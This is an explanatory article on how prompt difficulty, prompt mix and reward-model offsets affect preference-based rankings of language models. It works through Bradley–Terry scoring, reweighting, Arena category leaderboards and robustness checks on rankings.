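# Prompt difficulty and baseline-relative scoring in preference evaluations

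## How preference scores are made and where the prompt enters them

A preference evaluation scores language models by asking people which model's response they prefer. It suits requests that have no answer key, such as writing a cover letter, because most readers can still say which of two letters they would rather send. The prompts also affect a model's score. Some prompts get good answers from almost every model and others get weak answers from all of them, so a model's average can rise or fall because of what people happened to ask it. Evaluators try to correct for this by measuring each prompt's difficulty, or by scoring a response relative to a baseline, such as a fixed model's answer to the same prompt or the average answer to it.

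### Policies, judges and reward models

Preference evaluations test a policy, meaning a language model viewed as a source of responses. The same network given different standing instructions counts as a different policy because it responds differently.

A judge, either a person or another language model, picks the better of two responses or rates each one. *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026) describes Chatbot Arena as a public rating site where anyone can submit a prompt and rank two anonymous responses from different models. A policy's win rate is the share of prompts on which the judge prefers its response to its opponent's, with a tie counted as half a win. A policy that wins on 50 prompts out of 100, ties on 20 and loses on 30 has a win rate of 60 percent. Many evaluations compare every policy with the same opponent, called the baseline model.

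A reward model takes a prompt and a response and outputs a single number meant to track human preference. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) describes the usual construction, in which a small extra layer computes that number from a language model's final internal state. Developers use reward models to train policies, pick the best of several candidate responses, and filter training data. Because a reward model only approximates human preference, testing one requires ratings to treat as the truth, called oracle scores, which come from either people or a stronger model.

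Much of the arithmetic that turns verdicts into scores comes from the Bradley–Terry model. It gives each competitor $i$ a positive strength $p_i$ and sets the chance that $i$ beats $j$ at $p_i/(p_i+p_j)$. Writing each strength as $p_i = e^{r_i}$, where the score $r_i$ can be any number, gives

$$P(i \text{ beats } j) = \frac{e^{r_i}}{e^{r_i}+e^{r_j}} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_i-r_j)}} = \sigma(r_i-r_j).$$

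The chance of winning depends only on the difference between the two scores. Equal scores give each side a 50 percent chance, a lead of 1 gives the higher scorer a 73 percent chance, and a lead of 2 gives it an 88 percent chance, whether the scores are 2 and 0 or 102 and 100.

Evaluators use this formula to rank policies, fitting one score per policy to all the votes together. They also use it to train reward models, which give every response to every prompt its own score.

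The formula is an approximation in both uses. It assumes that the odds between two competitors depend only on their scores, not on how similar the competitors are. *Similar Models, Broken Odds* (2026) tested that assumption on Chatbot Arena votes and found that it fails for related models. Contests between versions of the same model were more decisive than the pooled scores imply, by a factor of 1.31 to 1.44 in most checks, where 1 would mean no departure. For related models of different sizes, the factor was 1.09 on the hardest prompts and 1.51 on the easiest.

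### The parts of a score

Suppose policy $m$ answers prompt $x$ and the response gets a score. One can write that score as a sum:

$$s_{mx} = \mu + \alpha_m + \beta_x + \gamma_{mx} + \varepsilon_{mx}.$$

The overall mean, $\mu$, is the average score over all policies and prompts. The model effect, $\alpha_m$, is how far policy $m$'s average score is above or below $\mu$, and it is usually what a leaderboard is meant to estimate. The prompt effect, $\beta_x$, is how far the average score on prompt $x$, across all policies, is above or below $\mu$. A hard prompt has a negative prompt effect, but so does a prompt whose responses a judge marks down for reasons unrelated to difficulty. The prompt-by-model interaction, $\gamma_{mx}$, captures policy $m$ doing unusually well or badly on prompt $x$, as a policy that is good at code might on a programming question. Noise, $\varepsilon_{mx}$, is whatever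 would change if the policy answered again or the judge scored again.

Sums of this kind are much older than language models. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) uses one with two-way interactions and draws on generalizability theory, a statistical treatment of measurement error that Cronbach and colleagues set out in 1972. Its practical lesson is that variation from the particular items, wordings and repeated runs shrinks as an evaluator averages over more of them, but contributions from fixed choices, such as the scoring method, do not. For example, adding a thousand prompts would not remove a judge's bias against short answers. To reduce the effect of a fixed choice, an evaluator has to vary the choice itself.

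The last two parts of the sum, the policy-prompt interaction and random noise, are hard to tell apart. With one response and one verdict per policy and prompt, an evaluator who sees a surprisingly low score cannot know whether the policy is bad at that prompt or scored low by chance. *Same Text, Different Numbers* (2026) had the same problem when seven language models rated a common set of texts. The residual, 32.2 percent of the variation, mixed random noise with real differences in how particular models interpret particular texts. An evaluator can separate the two by having the policy answer the same prompt several times. If the shortfall persists, it comes from the interaction.

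In an invented example, quality ranges from 0 to 10, there is no noise, and there are two kinds of prompt.

| Policy | Quality on easy prompts | Quality on hard prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 8 | 4 |
| A | 8 | 4 |
| B | 8.5 | 5 |
| C | 9.5 | 4 |

With equal numbers of easy and hard prompts, the mean of the whole table is 6.375. The prompt effects are +2.125 for easy prompts and −2.125 for hard ones. Policies B and C both average 6.75, so each has a model effect of +0.375. Without any interaction, both would score 8.875 on easy prompts and 4.625 on hard ones. C actually scores 9.5 and 4, so its interactions are +0.625 on easy prompts and −0.625 on hard ones. B scores 8.5 and 5, so its interactions are −0.375 and +0.375. Because C beats B on easy prompts and loses to it on hard ones, their ranking depends on the share of easy prompts in the evaluation.

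### When policies answer different prompts

No such doubt hangs over A and B. B is better by half a point on easy prompts and by a full point on hard ones. Suppose, though, that the two policies serve different users. A gets mostly simple requests, 80 percent of them easy, while B has a name for difficult work and only 20 percent of its prompts are easy. Their averages are

$$A: \; 0.8 \times 8 + 0.2 \times 4 = 7.2, \qquad B: \; 0.2 \times 8.5 + 0.8 \times 5 = 5.7.$$

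A leads by 1.5 points although B gives better answers to both kinds of prompt. A's easier prompts raised its average by 2.4 points. On B's prompts, A would have averaged 4.8 and trailed B by 0.9.

Statisticians call this reversal Simpson's paradox. In a well-known medical example, open surgery succeeded with 93 percent of small kidney stones, against 87 percent for closed procedures, and with 73 percent of large stones, against 69 percent. Closed procedures still had the higher overall success rate, 83 percent to 78, because doctors mostly used open surgery for large stones. Bonovas and Piovani (2023), in *Simpson's Paradox in Clinical Research*, attribute the paradox to an overlooked confounding variable that is unevenly allocated between the groups. Evaluators of language models can usually remove the uneven allocation by giving every policy the same prompts, but they can't do this when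 the scores come from logs of ordinary use, where users choose which prompts each policy receives.

Modrzejewski and Radzikowski (2026), in *Poolwise*, tested the problem with real models. They used five small policies, of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, and 356 single-turn prompts, which they split once by length and once by topic to make four prompt mixes. In each of twenty trials, they assigned each policy one mix at random and ranked the policies by their average score from a reward model. For some reward models the ranking always matched the one from full coverage, while for the worst it differed in 12 of the 20 trials. A single swap between close neighbours counts as a difference, so this result does not necessarily mean that the rankings changed much. The mixes also differed fairly little. Splitting by topic moved the average reward by less than 0.15 standard deviations, far less than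 the gap between easy and hard prompts in the invented example.

Head-to-head voting partly controls for prompt difficulty, because both models in a Chatbot Arena contest answer the same prompt. However, different pairs of models may still get different prompts. *Similar Models, Broken Odds* checked for this by sorting votes into 24 groups by difficulty, code, language and turn, then reweighting each pair's votes to match the prompt mix of unrelated pairs. After this correction, the factor for versions of the same model was 1.37, within the range of the other checks. Related and unrelated pairs had similar prompts even before reweighting. Prompt differences therefore do not explain the result, as far as those four features capture them.

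### What Bradley–Terry training leaves open

In the invented example, the prompt effect was a real difference in quality, but in a reward model's scores it may be partly or wholly arbitrary because of how developers train most reward models.

The training data usually consist of a prompt $x$, a response $y_c$ that the judge chose and a response $y_r$ that the judge rejected. Training adjusts the network to reduce the loss

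$$L = -\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_c) - r(x,y_r)\big),$$

which is small when the chosen response scores well above the rejected one. Now take any function $c(x)$ that depends on the prompt alone, and add it to every score:

$$r'(x,y) = r(x,y) + c(x).$$

For any two responses to the same prompt,

$$r'(x,y_1) - r'(x,y_2) = r(x,y_1) + c(x) - r(x,y_2) - c(x) = r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2).$$

Adding the same number to the scores of all responses to a prompt doesn't change the differences between them, so the predicted chance of each preference and the loss on each training example stay the same. If two responses score 3 and 1, the model predicts an 88 percent chance that the judge prefers the first, and the loss when the judge does so is 0.127. Scores of 103 and 101 give the same figures. A developer could add 100 to one prompt's scores and subtract 7 from another's without changing how well the model fits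 the data. *From Approximation to Emergence* (Zhao, 2026) proves this and concludes that a reward model's zero level is arbitrary for each prompt.

A ranking of policies has much less of this freedom. *Alternative Strategies for Active Learning with Bayesian Bradley Terry Model* (2026) points out that such a ranking needs one constraint to fix the location of its scores, and makes them sum to zero. One constraint is enough when chains of comparisons connect every policy to every other. Comparisons between responses to the same prompt don't connect one prompt to another, so each prompt has its own free constant, and a dataset of ten thousand prompts has ten thousand of them.

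The offset $c(x)$ cancels because the usual data compare responses to the same prompt. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) observes that no theoretical rule limits Bradley–Terry comparisons to responses that share a prompt. If a judge compared $y_1$, written for prompt $x_1$, with $y_2$, written for prompt $x_2$, the difference in scores would contain $c(x_1) - c(x_2)$, and changing the offsets would usually change the loss. The paper also argues that cross-prompt pairs can give cleaner labels, because their scores tend to lie further apart than those of same-prompt pairs. But the judge would have to answer stranger questions, such as whether a decent poem is better than a good explanation of a tax form.

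A developer can also determine the offset by training the network to reproduce human ratings and penalizing the squared error. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski show that the average penalty for a prompt then includes the squared gap between its mean score and its mean rating. If a reward model scores all the responses to one prompt three points too high, its average squared error on that prompt is at least nine, and training lowers the scores.

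In a real reward model, $c(x)$ is an unplanned result of the starting weights and whatever features of the prompt happen to influence the output. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski give some idea of its effects. They used seventeen released reward models and judges to score responses from HelpSteer2, a public set of responses with human helpfulness ratings, and split the single-turn prompts at the median length. All seventeen gave lower average scores on the longer prompts, by 0.02 to 0.39 standard deviations. The human ratings differed by only 0.05 between the halves, with an interval that included zero. Treating the raw scores as measures of quality would therefore suggest that longer prompts get worse answers, a conclusion the human ratings give little support. The missing constraint on $c(x)$ cannot be the whole explanation, since some of the seventeen were trained on ratings. The difference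 between the scorer's gap and the human gap was also clear for only ten of the seventeen.

Direct preference optimization is one training method that uses this cancellation. It trains a policy on comparisons without a separate reward model. In Zhao's derivation, the trained policy implies a reward for each response, and that reward includes a term that depends only on the prompt and would be impractical to compute. Subtracting the rewards of two responses to the same prompt removes the term, so the method never has to compute it. Because they are computed without this term, the implied rewards have no common zero across prompts.

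### Three questions an evaluation may ask

How much this matters depends on whether the evaluator wants to find the best response to a particular prompt, the best policy over a stated mix of prompts, or the best responses in a pool that spans many prompts.

The prompt effect doesn't matter when choosing among responses to one prompt, because every candidate shares it, but it can make a judge look more useful for that choice than it is. Landesberg (2026), in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, had a language model judge rate four responses to each of 5,000 Chatbot Arena prompts from 0 to 100. Across all responses, the judge's ratings had a correlation of 0.47 with the oracle scores, which many teams would accept. Subtracting each prompt's own mean from both sets of scores lowered the correlation to 0.27. Choosing the response the judge rated highest achieved only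 21 percent of the improvement over random choice that perfect choices would have brought. Most of the variation in both sets of scores was between prompts, so both could be low for a prompt's responses but rank those responses differently.

Part of that failure came from the form of the question. The judge used only about 20 distinct ratings and tied two thirds of the pairs of similar candidates. When Landesberg asked the same judge to pick the better response in each of 7,000 pairs, ties fell from 59.8 to 3.9 percent and the captured improvement rose from 21.1 to 61.2 percent. Those pairs included 500 with one deliberately unhelpful response, which raised the overall figures, and picking from two is easier than picking from four. Still, the judge could evidently tell apart many responses it had rated the same.

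For a comparison of policies, the prompt effect cancels on one condition, which is that all the policies answer the same prompts. Adding $c(x)$ to the scores then raises every policy's average by the same amount. If A answers one set of prompts and B another, the gap between their averages becomes

$$(\bar r_A - \bar r_B) + (\bar c_A - \bar c_B),$$

where $\bar c_A$ and $\bar c_B$ are the average offsets over the two sets. The second bracket can produce a reversal like that of A and B even when the two sets are equally hard, if the reward model happens to score one set generously. The interaction does not cancel even on identical prompts, and for that reason "best policy" has no definite meaning until the evaluator states the mix. Agreement between judge and oracle across all prompts is a less misleading measure here than in choosing a single response, and Landesberg accepts that it can be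 appropriate when the goal is only to benchmark models.

The offset does harm when responses to different prompts are selected from one pool. A developer who keeps the top 30 percent of responses as training data, or accepts every response above a fixed threshold, compares scores from different prompts directly. Suppose each of the four policies in the example responds to one easy and one hard prompt, and the developer keeps the two highest-scoring responses of the eight. If the reward model's scores equal true quality, the developer keeps the easy-prompt responses from C and B, which score 9.5 and 8.5, for an average of 9. If a second reward model adds 4 to every score on the hard prompt, B's response to that prompt rises from 5 to 9 and displaces B's easy-prompt response, and the average true quality of the kept pair falls to 7.25. The two reward models rank the responses to each prompt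 identically, so they would get the same result on a test of accuracy within prompts.

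## Choosing the prompts and checking whether the ranking depends on them

Policies B and C in the invented example tie at 6.75 when half the prompts are easy. At any other share, one of them wins. With 80 percent easy prompts, the averages are

$$B: \; 0.8 \times 8.5 + 0.2 \times 5 = 7.8, \qquad C: \; 0.8 \times 9.5 + 0.2 \times 4 = 8.4,$$

so C leads by 0.6. With 20 percent easy prompts, they are

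$$B: \; 0.2 \times 8.5 + 0.8 \times 5 = 5.7, \qquad C: \; 0.2 \times 9.5 + 0.8 \times 4 = 5.1,$$

and B leads by the same margin. If $p$ is the share of easy prompts, C's lead over B is $2p - 1$, which changes sign at one half. B's lead over A is $1 - 0.5p$, which is positive at every share. An evaluator can therefore report that B is better than A without knowing what users will ask, but has to commit to a mix of prompts before ranking B and C.

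### Stating the target mix and sampling from it

A target mix is the population of prompts that the evaluator wants the result to apply to. A company choosing a model for customer support might define it as every opening message customers sent in the past three months, with each message counting once. These details can affect the ranking. If each customer counted once instead, a few heavy users would lose most of their influence, and a different three months might bring different questions. On Chatbot Arena, now called Arena, the shares of hard, coding and mathematics prompts have risen since the launch in April 2023. Arena's *Definitions, Methods, and Insights* reports that the share of hard prompts goes up during the school year.

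The users of a public leaderboard determine its mix of prompts, and that mix can decide the ranking. Scale AI, a data-labelling company, runs a leaderboard called Showdown inside a chat application, where users occasionally compare a response from their current model with one from another. For the *SEAL Showdown Technical Report* (2025), a language model rated the difficulty of the prompts from 1 to 5, and most got 3 or less. The company also compared Claude models with and without extended thinking, in which the model works through a problem at length before answering. The thinking versions did better on difficult prompts and about the same on the rest, but difficult prompts were too rare to raise their ranking. In September 2025, Claude Opus 4.1 scored 1,094 without thinking and 1,067 with it. Part of that gap comes from a statistical adjustment for loading time, which lowers the scores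 of slow models. Even so, a buyer with mostly difficult prompts could choose the wrong version by following the overall ranking.

The ranking can also depend on who writes the prompts. *How Profession Shapes LLM Usage* (Gu, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) examined more than 580,000 prompts and 100,000 comparisons from Showdown. It found that users' professions affected both what they asked and which models they preferred, and that topic alone did not account for this. A ranking from a sample with the right topics could still be wrong for a law firm if engineers did most of the voting.

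The simplest way to match a target mix is to draw prompts from it at random. The drawback is that rare kinds of prompt get very little coverage. If 5 percent of a firm's prompts are legal questions, a random sample of 400 will contain about 20 of them. The evaluator can instead divide the prompts into groups, draw enough from each, and combine the group averages using the target shares:

$$\bar s_m = \sum_g q_g \, \bar s_{mg}.$$

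Here $q_g$ is group $g$'s share of the target mix and $\bar s_{mg}$ is policy $m$'s average score on the prompts from that group. This is the same as giving every prompt in the group a weight of $q_g/f_g$, where $f_g$ is the group's share of the sample. If half the sample is easy and the target is 80 percent easy, each easy prompt gets a weight of 1.6 and each hard prompt 0.4. For head-to-head votes, the evaluator multiplies each vote's contribution to the Bradley–Terry fit by its prompt's weight.

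Reweighting reduces precision. A common measure of this is the effective sample size, which is the square of the summed weights divided by the sum of the squared weights. With 1,000 prompts, half of them easy, the weights above give an effective size of 735. If only 20 of the 1,000 were easy, each would need a weight of 40 to reach the same target, and the effective size would fall to about 31. Reweighting cannot correct for a kind of prompt that is missing from the sample.

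Reweighting also corrects only each group's share of the prompts. It assumes that the sampled prompts in each group resemble the target's prompts in that group, but coding questions from a public website may not resemble a bank's. Selecting prompts by how well they separate strong policies from weak ones, using parameters fitted to earlier results, also changes the mix of prompts.

### Arena's category leaderboards

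Arena publishes separate rankings for many kinds of prompt, so readers can look for one close to their own target. Each message can have several category tags or none. Arena ranks models in a category by applying the overall leaderboard's method to the conversations with that tag. The rank spread column shows the range of positions that the confidence intervals allow (Arena, 2026).

Simple rules assign some of the tags. A query counts as long if it has more than 500 tokens (words or pieces of words), and a prompt counts as coding if it contains programming keywords or blocks of code. Other categories require judgment. For hard prompts, Arena wrote a checklist of seven criteria, including specificity, domain knowledge and complexity, and had a language model apply it. When Arena tested its creative-writing classifier against labels from GPT-4o-mini, the classifier found 96.6 percent of the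 creative prompts, but a third of the prompts it tagged did not belong in the category. A category leaderboard can therefore include many votes on prompts that don't belong in it.

The categories and the overall mix both change over time. According to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026), Arena added eight occupational categories, such as law and medicine, in November 2025, and an Expert category the same day. The Expert category contains the 5.5 percent of prompts that Arena considers the most specific and demanding, whereas the older Hard category contains about a third of all prompts. A month earlier, Arena had narrowed the Coding category to exclude prompts that merely looked like code, and applied the new rule to old votes.

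A larger change came in May 2026, when Arena began counting votes from ordinary one-model chats that the site had turned into comparisons. Those prompts tend to be longer and harder, and more of them involve coding. Arena adjusted for two biases it found in the new votes, one toward the response on the left and the other toward models from the developer whose model had written the earlier responses in the chat. The adjustments don't correct for the new mix of prompts, so a model's overall score could shift that summer even if its developer had changed nothing. Filtering also determines which prompts count. Arena now screens underspecified prompts out of its image leaderboard because they distort the rankings.

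Arena compared its category rankings using Kendall correlations, which measure how consistently two rankings put pairs of models in the same order. The correlations were all fairly high. The rankings for coding, mathematics and hard prompts agreed more with one another than with the ranking for creative writing. Two long rankings can correlate highly and still have different winners, because most pairs of models are far apart and keep their order on almost any prompts. Jung, Lee and colleagues (2026) analysed the same site's data in *Who Defines "Best"?* and argue that users should be able to define their own leaderboards, since a single score reflects the priorities of whoever designed the evaluation.

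### Separating real changes in rank from noise

A category leaderboard uses only some of the votes, so its order can differ from the overall one by chance. Avelar Menendez, Liu and Dai (2026), in *Prompt-Dependent Ranking of Large Language Models with Uncertainty Quantification*, address this by letting each model's Bradley–Terry score depend on the prompt:

$$\theta_i(x) = \beta_{0i} + x^{\top}\beta_i.$$

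The vector $x$ lists features of the prompt, such as its category tags. Model $i$ has a base score $\beta_{0i}$, and each entry of $\beta_i$ is the amount one feature adds to or subtracts from that score.

They then compute a confidence interval for the difference between each pair of models. If the interval excludes zero, they can tell which model is better on that kind of prompt. Counting these clear wins and losses gives the range of ranks each model could hold. For example, among ten models, one that clearly loses to two others and clearly beats five must rank third, fourth or fifth.

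Avelar Menendez and colleagues took ten models and ten tags from a public set of about 140,000 Arena votes and left out ties. The table shows some of their estimated ranks for single-tag prompts, with 95 percent confidence ranges in brackets.

| Model | Code | Math | Creativity | Specificity | Problem solving |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-4o | 2 (1–4) | 3 (1–7) | 3 (2–7) | 3 (2–9) | 3 (1–8) |
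| Qwen-Max | 1 (1–4) | 1 (1–7) | 4 (2–9) | 10 (6–10) | 2 (1–8) |
| Grok-4 | 5 (3–8) | 2 (1–7) | 1 (1–2) | 1 (1) | 9 (6–10) |
| Amazon Nova Pro | 10 (9–10) | 9 (7–10) | 10 (10) | 8 (2–10) | 8 (1–10) |

Some of these changes in rank are too large for noise to explain. Grok-4 ranks first for specificity and no higher than sixth for problem solving. Qwen-Max is in the top four for code and the bottom five for specificity. But the order of the top three in mathematics is unreliable, because each could rank anywhere from first to seventh.

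The ranges apply to each model and category separately, so about five in every 100 could miss the true rank. The formula also assumes that the effects of tags add up, which may not be true for real prompts, most of which have several tags. This assumption matters most for the study's sharpest contrast, in which Grok-4 ranks last on a mixture of six tags that represents complex coding and first on a mixture that represents creative work.

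The results for prompt length were less definite. In an older set of about 55,000 votes, Avelar Menendez and colleagues compared five models and found a fairly clear order for prompts of 14 to 88 tokens, with GPT-4-1106 first, GPT-4-0613 second and Vicuna-7b last. The range of possible ranks for each model widened as prompts got longer, and above 1,127 tokens every model could have held any rank. The ranges widen because the method fits a straight line between length and score, so a small uncertainty about the slope becomes a large uncertainty about the score for long prompts. They therefore don't show that the five models are equally good at long prompts.

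In *Leaderboard Hacking*, Fleisig, Baumann and colleagues (2026) measured how far a change in the mix of prompts can move a model in the overall ranking. They used more than 100,000 Arena votes on 55 models. For each model, they found the language in which it ranked highest, added up to 10,000 copies of existing votes in that language, and refitted the ranking. Some models rose by as many as 15 places, including one that went from 33rd to 18th when the extra votes came from Hungarian prompts. When they grouped prompts by complexity, creativity, domain knowledge and mathematics instead of language, the largest rise was 14 places.

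These are the largest rises, for the most favourable category, so they are weak evidence of what an ordinary drift in the mix would do. The 10,000 added votes, all from that category, would make up about 9 percent of the enlarged set. Chance probably exaggerated the effect as well. A language needed only 20 votes to qualify, and with so few, a model can easily look strong by luck in one of some 40 languages. Copying a lucky result thousands of times then makes it look like solid evidence. A model's rise in rank also depended on its rivals' scores, because a model just below a cluster of close rivals could pass several of them with a small gain in score.

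As a remedy, Fleisig and colleagues suggest sorting prompts into groups and giving each group equal weight, so that a surge of prompts in one group can't swing the result. Equal weights are still a choice of mix, though, and one that few users would recognize as their own. A language with 20 votes would count as much as English, even though a result from 20 votes is noisy.

### Predicting a leaderboard for any mix

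Narrow categories get few votes. *Prompt-to-Leaderboard* (Frick, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports that database queries in SQL make up only 0.6 percent of Arena prompts. A stable ranking takes 3,000 to 5,000 votes, so Arena would have to collect around a million votes in all to rank models on SQL alone. Frick and colleagues instead trained a language model to predict the ranking from the text of a prompt.

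The predictor takes a prompt as input and outputs one Bradley–Terry score for each model on the leaderboard, which gives a predicted win rate for every pair of models on that prompt. An ordinary leaderboard is the special case where the scores are the same for every prompt. To build the predictor, the researchers took small language models of 135 million to 7 billion parameters, replaced the next-word prediction layer with one that outputs scores, and trained them on up to 1.5 million Arena votes covering 130 models. The predictor is never given the responses. It learns from the votes which models tend to win on which kinds of prompt, so it estimates the prompt-by-model interaction directly.

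Frick and colleagues show why averaging scores over the prompts in a target mix can give a misleading leaderboard. If one policy leads another by 6 on a quarter of the prompts and trails by 1 on the rest, its average lead is 0.75, which would correspond to a win rate of 68 percent. But it wins 99.8 percent of the time on the first group and 26.9 percent on the second, so its overall win rate is only 45 percent. The two figures differ because the large lead raises the average score a great deal but cannot raise the win rate on those prompts above 100 percent.

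For each pair of models, the method therefore computes the predicted win rate on every prompt in the mix and averages these rates, giving more weight to prompts that are more common in the target. It then finds the single set of Bradley–Terry scores that best fits those averages. A company could do this with its own prompt history, without collecting new votes.

Frick and colleagues tested the predictions on 41,507 votes held out of training, covering 34 models, using a measure of error that penalizes confident wrong predictions most heavily. The ordinary leaderboard predicted votes somewhat better than a coin flip. The best prompt-specific predictor improved on the leaderboard by several times as much as the leaderboard improved on a coin flip. A good deal of what decides a vote therefore depends on the match between model and prompt, which the ordinary leaderboard averages over.

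They also used the predictor as a router, sending each new prompt to the model with the highest predicted score. Over nine days in January 2025, the best router scored 1,389 on Chatbot Arena, against 1,364 for the strongest single model available to it. The router's score in its weakest category was 51 points higher than the best single model's score in its own weakest category.

When averaged over 100 to 250 prompts, the predictor's category rankings matched the actual votes almost as closely as was achievable. This test covered Chinese and mathematics prompts from the same site as the training votes. The evidence is weaker for prompts from other sources. On LiveBench, a set of 1,000 questions with objectively correct answers, the largest predictor's router scored 59.3, compared with 59.2 for the best single model. A company whose prompts differ from those on Arena should collect some votes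 of its own before relying on the predicted ranking.

One version of the method also uses a kind of vote that ordinary Bradley–Terry fitting cannot accommodate. Arena voters who dislike both responses can say that both are bad. Frick and colleagues imagine a bad model whose score is always zero and set the chance of such a vote at

$$P(\text{both bad}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{\beta_A} + e^{\beta_B}},$$

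where $\beta_A$ and $\beta_B$ are the two models' scores on the prompt. If both scores are 2, the chance is 6 percent. If both are 0, it is 33 percent, and if both are −2, it is 79 percent.

Using "both bad" votes gives the scores a meaningful zero. Ordinary Bradley–Terry fitting can't determine an offset added to every model's score on a prompt. Here the offset changes the predicted number of "both bad" votes, so the data determine it. When every model has a low score on a prompt, voters think the models generally answer it badly. In the researchers' analysis, GPT-4o-mini and the reasoning model o1 were about equally likely to satisfy voters with a suspenseful horror story, but they differed on arithmetic. The zero still depends on the voters. If people who ask mathematics questions are stricter than people who ask for stories, mathematics will seem harder for the models than it is.

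### When a few votes decide first place

Even when the mix of prompts is fixed, a ranking may depend on a small number of verdicts. In *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings*, Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025) looked for the smallest set of votes whose removal would change first place. In a set of 57,477 Chatbot Arena votes, removing two was enough to move GPT-4-1106-preview ahead of GPT-4-0125-preview into first place, and removing three changed the membership of the top five.

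Trying every pair of votes would have meant fitting the ranking about 1.65 billion times. Huang and colleagues used an approximation from statistics instead. Each vote $n$ gets a weight $w_n$, which is 1 if the vote counts and 0 if it does not. Let $\Delta$ be the leader's score minus the runner-up's. The derivative $\partial \Delta / \partial w_n$ measures how much the lead changes with a slight change in the weight of that vote, and the effect of removing a set $D$ of votes is roughly the sum of their separate effects:

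$$\Delta_{\text{after}} \approx \Delta - \sum_{n \in D} \frac{\partial \Delta}{\partial w_n}.$$

The evaluator sorts the votes by this derivative, removes those that support the lead most, and refits the ranking. The refit is exact, so every reversal that Huang and colleagues report is real. But the search may miss a set of votes whose removal would reverse the ranking, so a ranking that passes could still be fragile. On about 50,000 votes, the procedure took less than three minutes on a personal computer.

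Upsets have the most influence because, in a Bradley–Terry fit, a vote's pull on the scores is proportional to the difference between the outcome and the predicted probability. If a model has a 95 percent chance of winning, a loss pulls 19 times as hard as a win. Both decisive votes were upsets. GPT-4-1106-preview had lost to Vicuna-13b, ranked 43rd, and to StripedHyena-Nous-7b, ranked 45th.

This differs from ordinary sampling error, which is how much the result would vary with another random set of votes. In a random set, surprises in favour of one policy partly cancel surprises in favour of the other, but a worst-case search picks only the votes that push in one direction. If the win rates stay the same, collecting more votes reduces sampling error but doesn't change the share of votes that a worst-case removal needs. Suppose two policies have 10,000 votes each, and one wins 61 percent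 and the other 60 percent. The lead is about 1.4 standard errors, which chance could easily produce. With a million votes each, the same lead would be more than 14 standard errors. In both cases, removing 1.64 percent of the second policy's votes, all of them losses, would erase the lead.

A share as small as 0.003 percent mainly means that the top two scores were almost equal. Huang and colleagues found the same in other datasets, including professional basketball results.

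| Dataset | Judge | Votes or games removed to change first place | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena | People | 2 of 57,477 | 0.003% |
| NBA basketball | None | 17 of 109,892 | 0.015% |
| Chatbot Arena | Language model | 9 of 49,938 | 0.018% |
| Vision Arena | People | 28 of 29,845 | 0.094% |
| Search Arena | People | 61 of 24,469 | 0.25% |
| MT-bench | Language model | 40 of 2,400 | 1.67% |
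| MT-bench | People | 92 of 3,355 | 2.74% |

MT-bench has 80 questions written to separate models on skills such as reasoning, mathematics and writing, and expert annotators supplied the human votes. Huang and colleagues suggest that the careful questions and expert judges may explain why its ranking is more robust. This is plausible, but the comparison can't establish it, because MT-bench ranks only six models and a short list is less likely to have two near-equals at the top. The 92 votes are also only about as many as two questions together received on average, although the search picked them from the whole dataset.

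### Four checks on a ranking

An evaluator can begin by resampling whole prompts. This means drawing as many prompts as the evaluation contains, at random and with replacement, keeping all the responses and verdicts for each one, and computing the ranking again. Repeating this 1,000 times gives a distribution of rankings. Verdicts on the same prompt have to stay together because they are not independent. Resampling MT-bench's 3,355 votes one at a time would greatly overstate how much evidence its 80 questions provide. Standard errors that treat the votes as independent have the same problem. If B beats C in 990 of the 1,000 rankings, its lead does not depend much on which prompts the evaluator drew. If B beats C in only 600, the evaluator should call them tied or collect more prompts. Either result applies only to the mix the prompts came from.

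The second check is to remove one category at a time and rank the policies again. In the invented example, which has equal numbers of easy and hard prompts, removing the hard ones puts C ahead of B by a full point, and removing the easy ones puts B ahead by the same amount. If a policy's lead disappears when a category is removed, the lead comes from that category. It may still be a good reason to prefer the policy, provided the category belongs in the target mix, but readers should know about it. Because a smaller sample is also noisier, the evaluator should compare the change with the effect of removing the same number of prompts at random. The evaluator should also take care with overlapping tags, since removing Arena's Hard category would take out about a third of all prompts, including many that also count as coding or mathematics.

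The evaluator then reweights the results, first to the target shares and then across the range of shares they think possible. If the evaluation reports win rates, the baseline model should stay the same throughout, since changing it can also alter the ranking. The most useful result is the share at which two policies swap places, which for B and C is 50 percent easy prompts. A company that knows only that between 70 and 85 percent of its prompts are easy can choose C. If the range is 45 to 60 percent, the company needs to learn more about its users, and more votes on the existing prompts won't settle the choice. When a ranking holds across the whole range, as B's lead over A does, the evaluator doesn't need to know the exact mix. The effective sample size shows whether the reweighted result is based on enough prompts to be useful.

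Removing the most influential votes comes last, because the earlier checks help to interpret the result. If two votes can reverse a lead that resampling had already shown to be uncertain, this only confirms that the policies are close. If the lead was stable under resampling but removing a small share of the votes overturns it, the evaluator should read those votes and their prompts. Adding up the influence of all the votes on each prompt shows whether a few prompts are responsible. Some prompts may be garbled or have obvious misclicks. The evaluator can then write a rule that excludes every vote with such a problem, whichever policy it favoured, and fit the ranking again. The rule should cover all of these votes because deleting only the ones that the search found would put the runner-up first by construction.

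## Measuring how difficult a prompt is

Evaluators can use difficulty labels, such as Arena's Hard category, to decide which prompts get more weight, so they need to know what the labels measure. Researchers use "difficulty" to mean that policies tend to answer the prompt badly, that the judge or reward model tends to make mistakes on it, or that the two responses are too close in quality to tell apart.

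### Hard to answer, hard to judge, or too close

The three problems can occur separately, as this invented example shows. Quality again runs from 0 to 10, and the judge reads little Welsh.

| Prompt | Quality of the two responses | Judge picks the better one |
|---|---|---|
| Describe a sunset without using the letter e | 4 and 2 | 95% of the time |
| Translate a business letter into Welsh | 9 and 6 | 55% of the time |
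| Suggest a name for a grey cat | 9 and 9 | Neither is better |

The sunset prompt is hard to answer but easy to judge, because anyone can count the stray e's. The Welsh prompt gets good responses, and one is clearly better, but this judge can't tell which. The cat prompt is easy to answer, and its responses are equally good, so no judge could find a better one. The votes on the Welsh and cat prompts both split almost evenly, so an evaluator who saw only the verdicts would have trouble telling the two prompts apart. Asking a fluent Welsh speaker would settle only the Welsh comparison.

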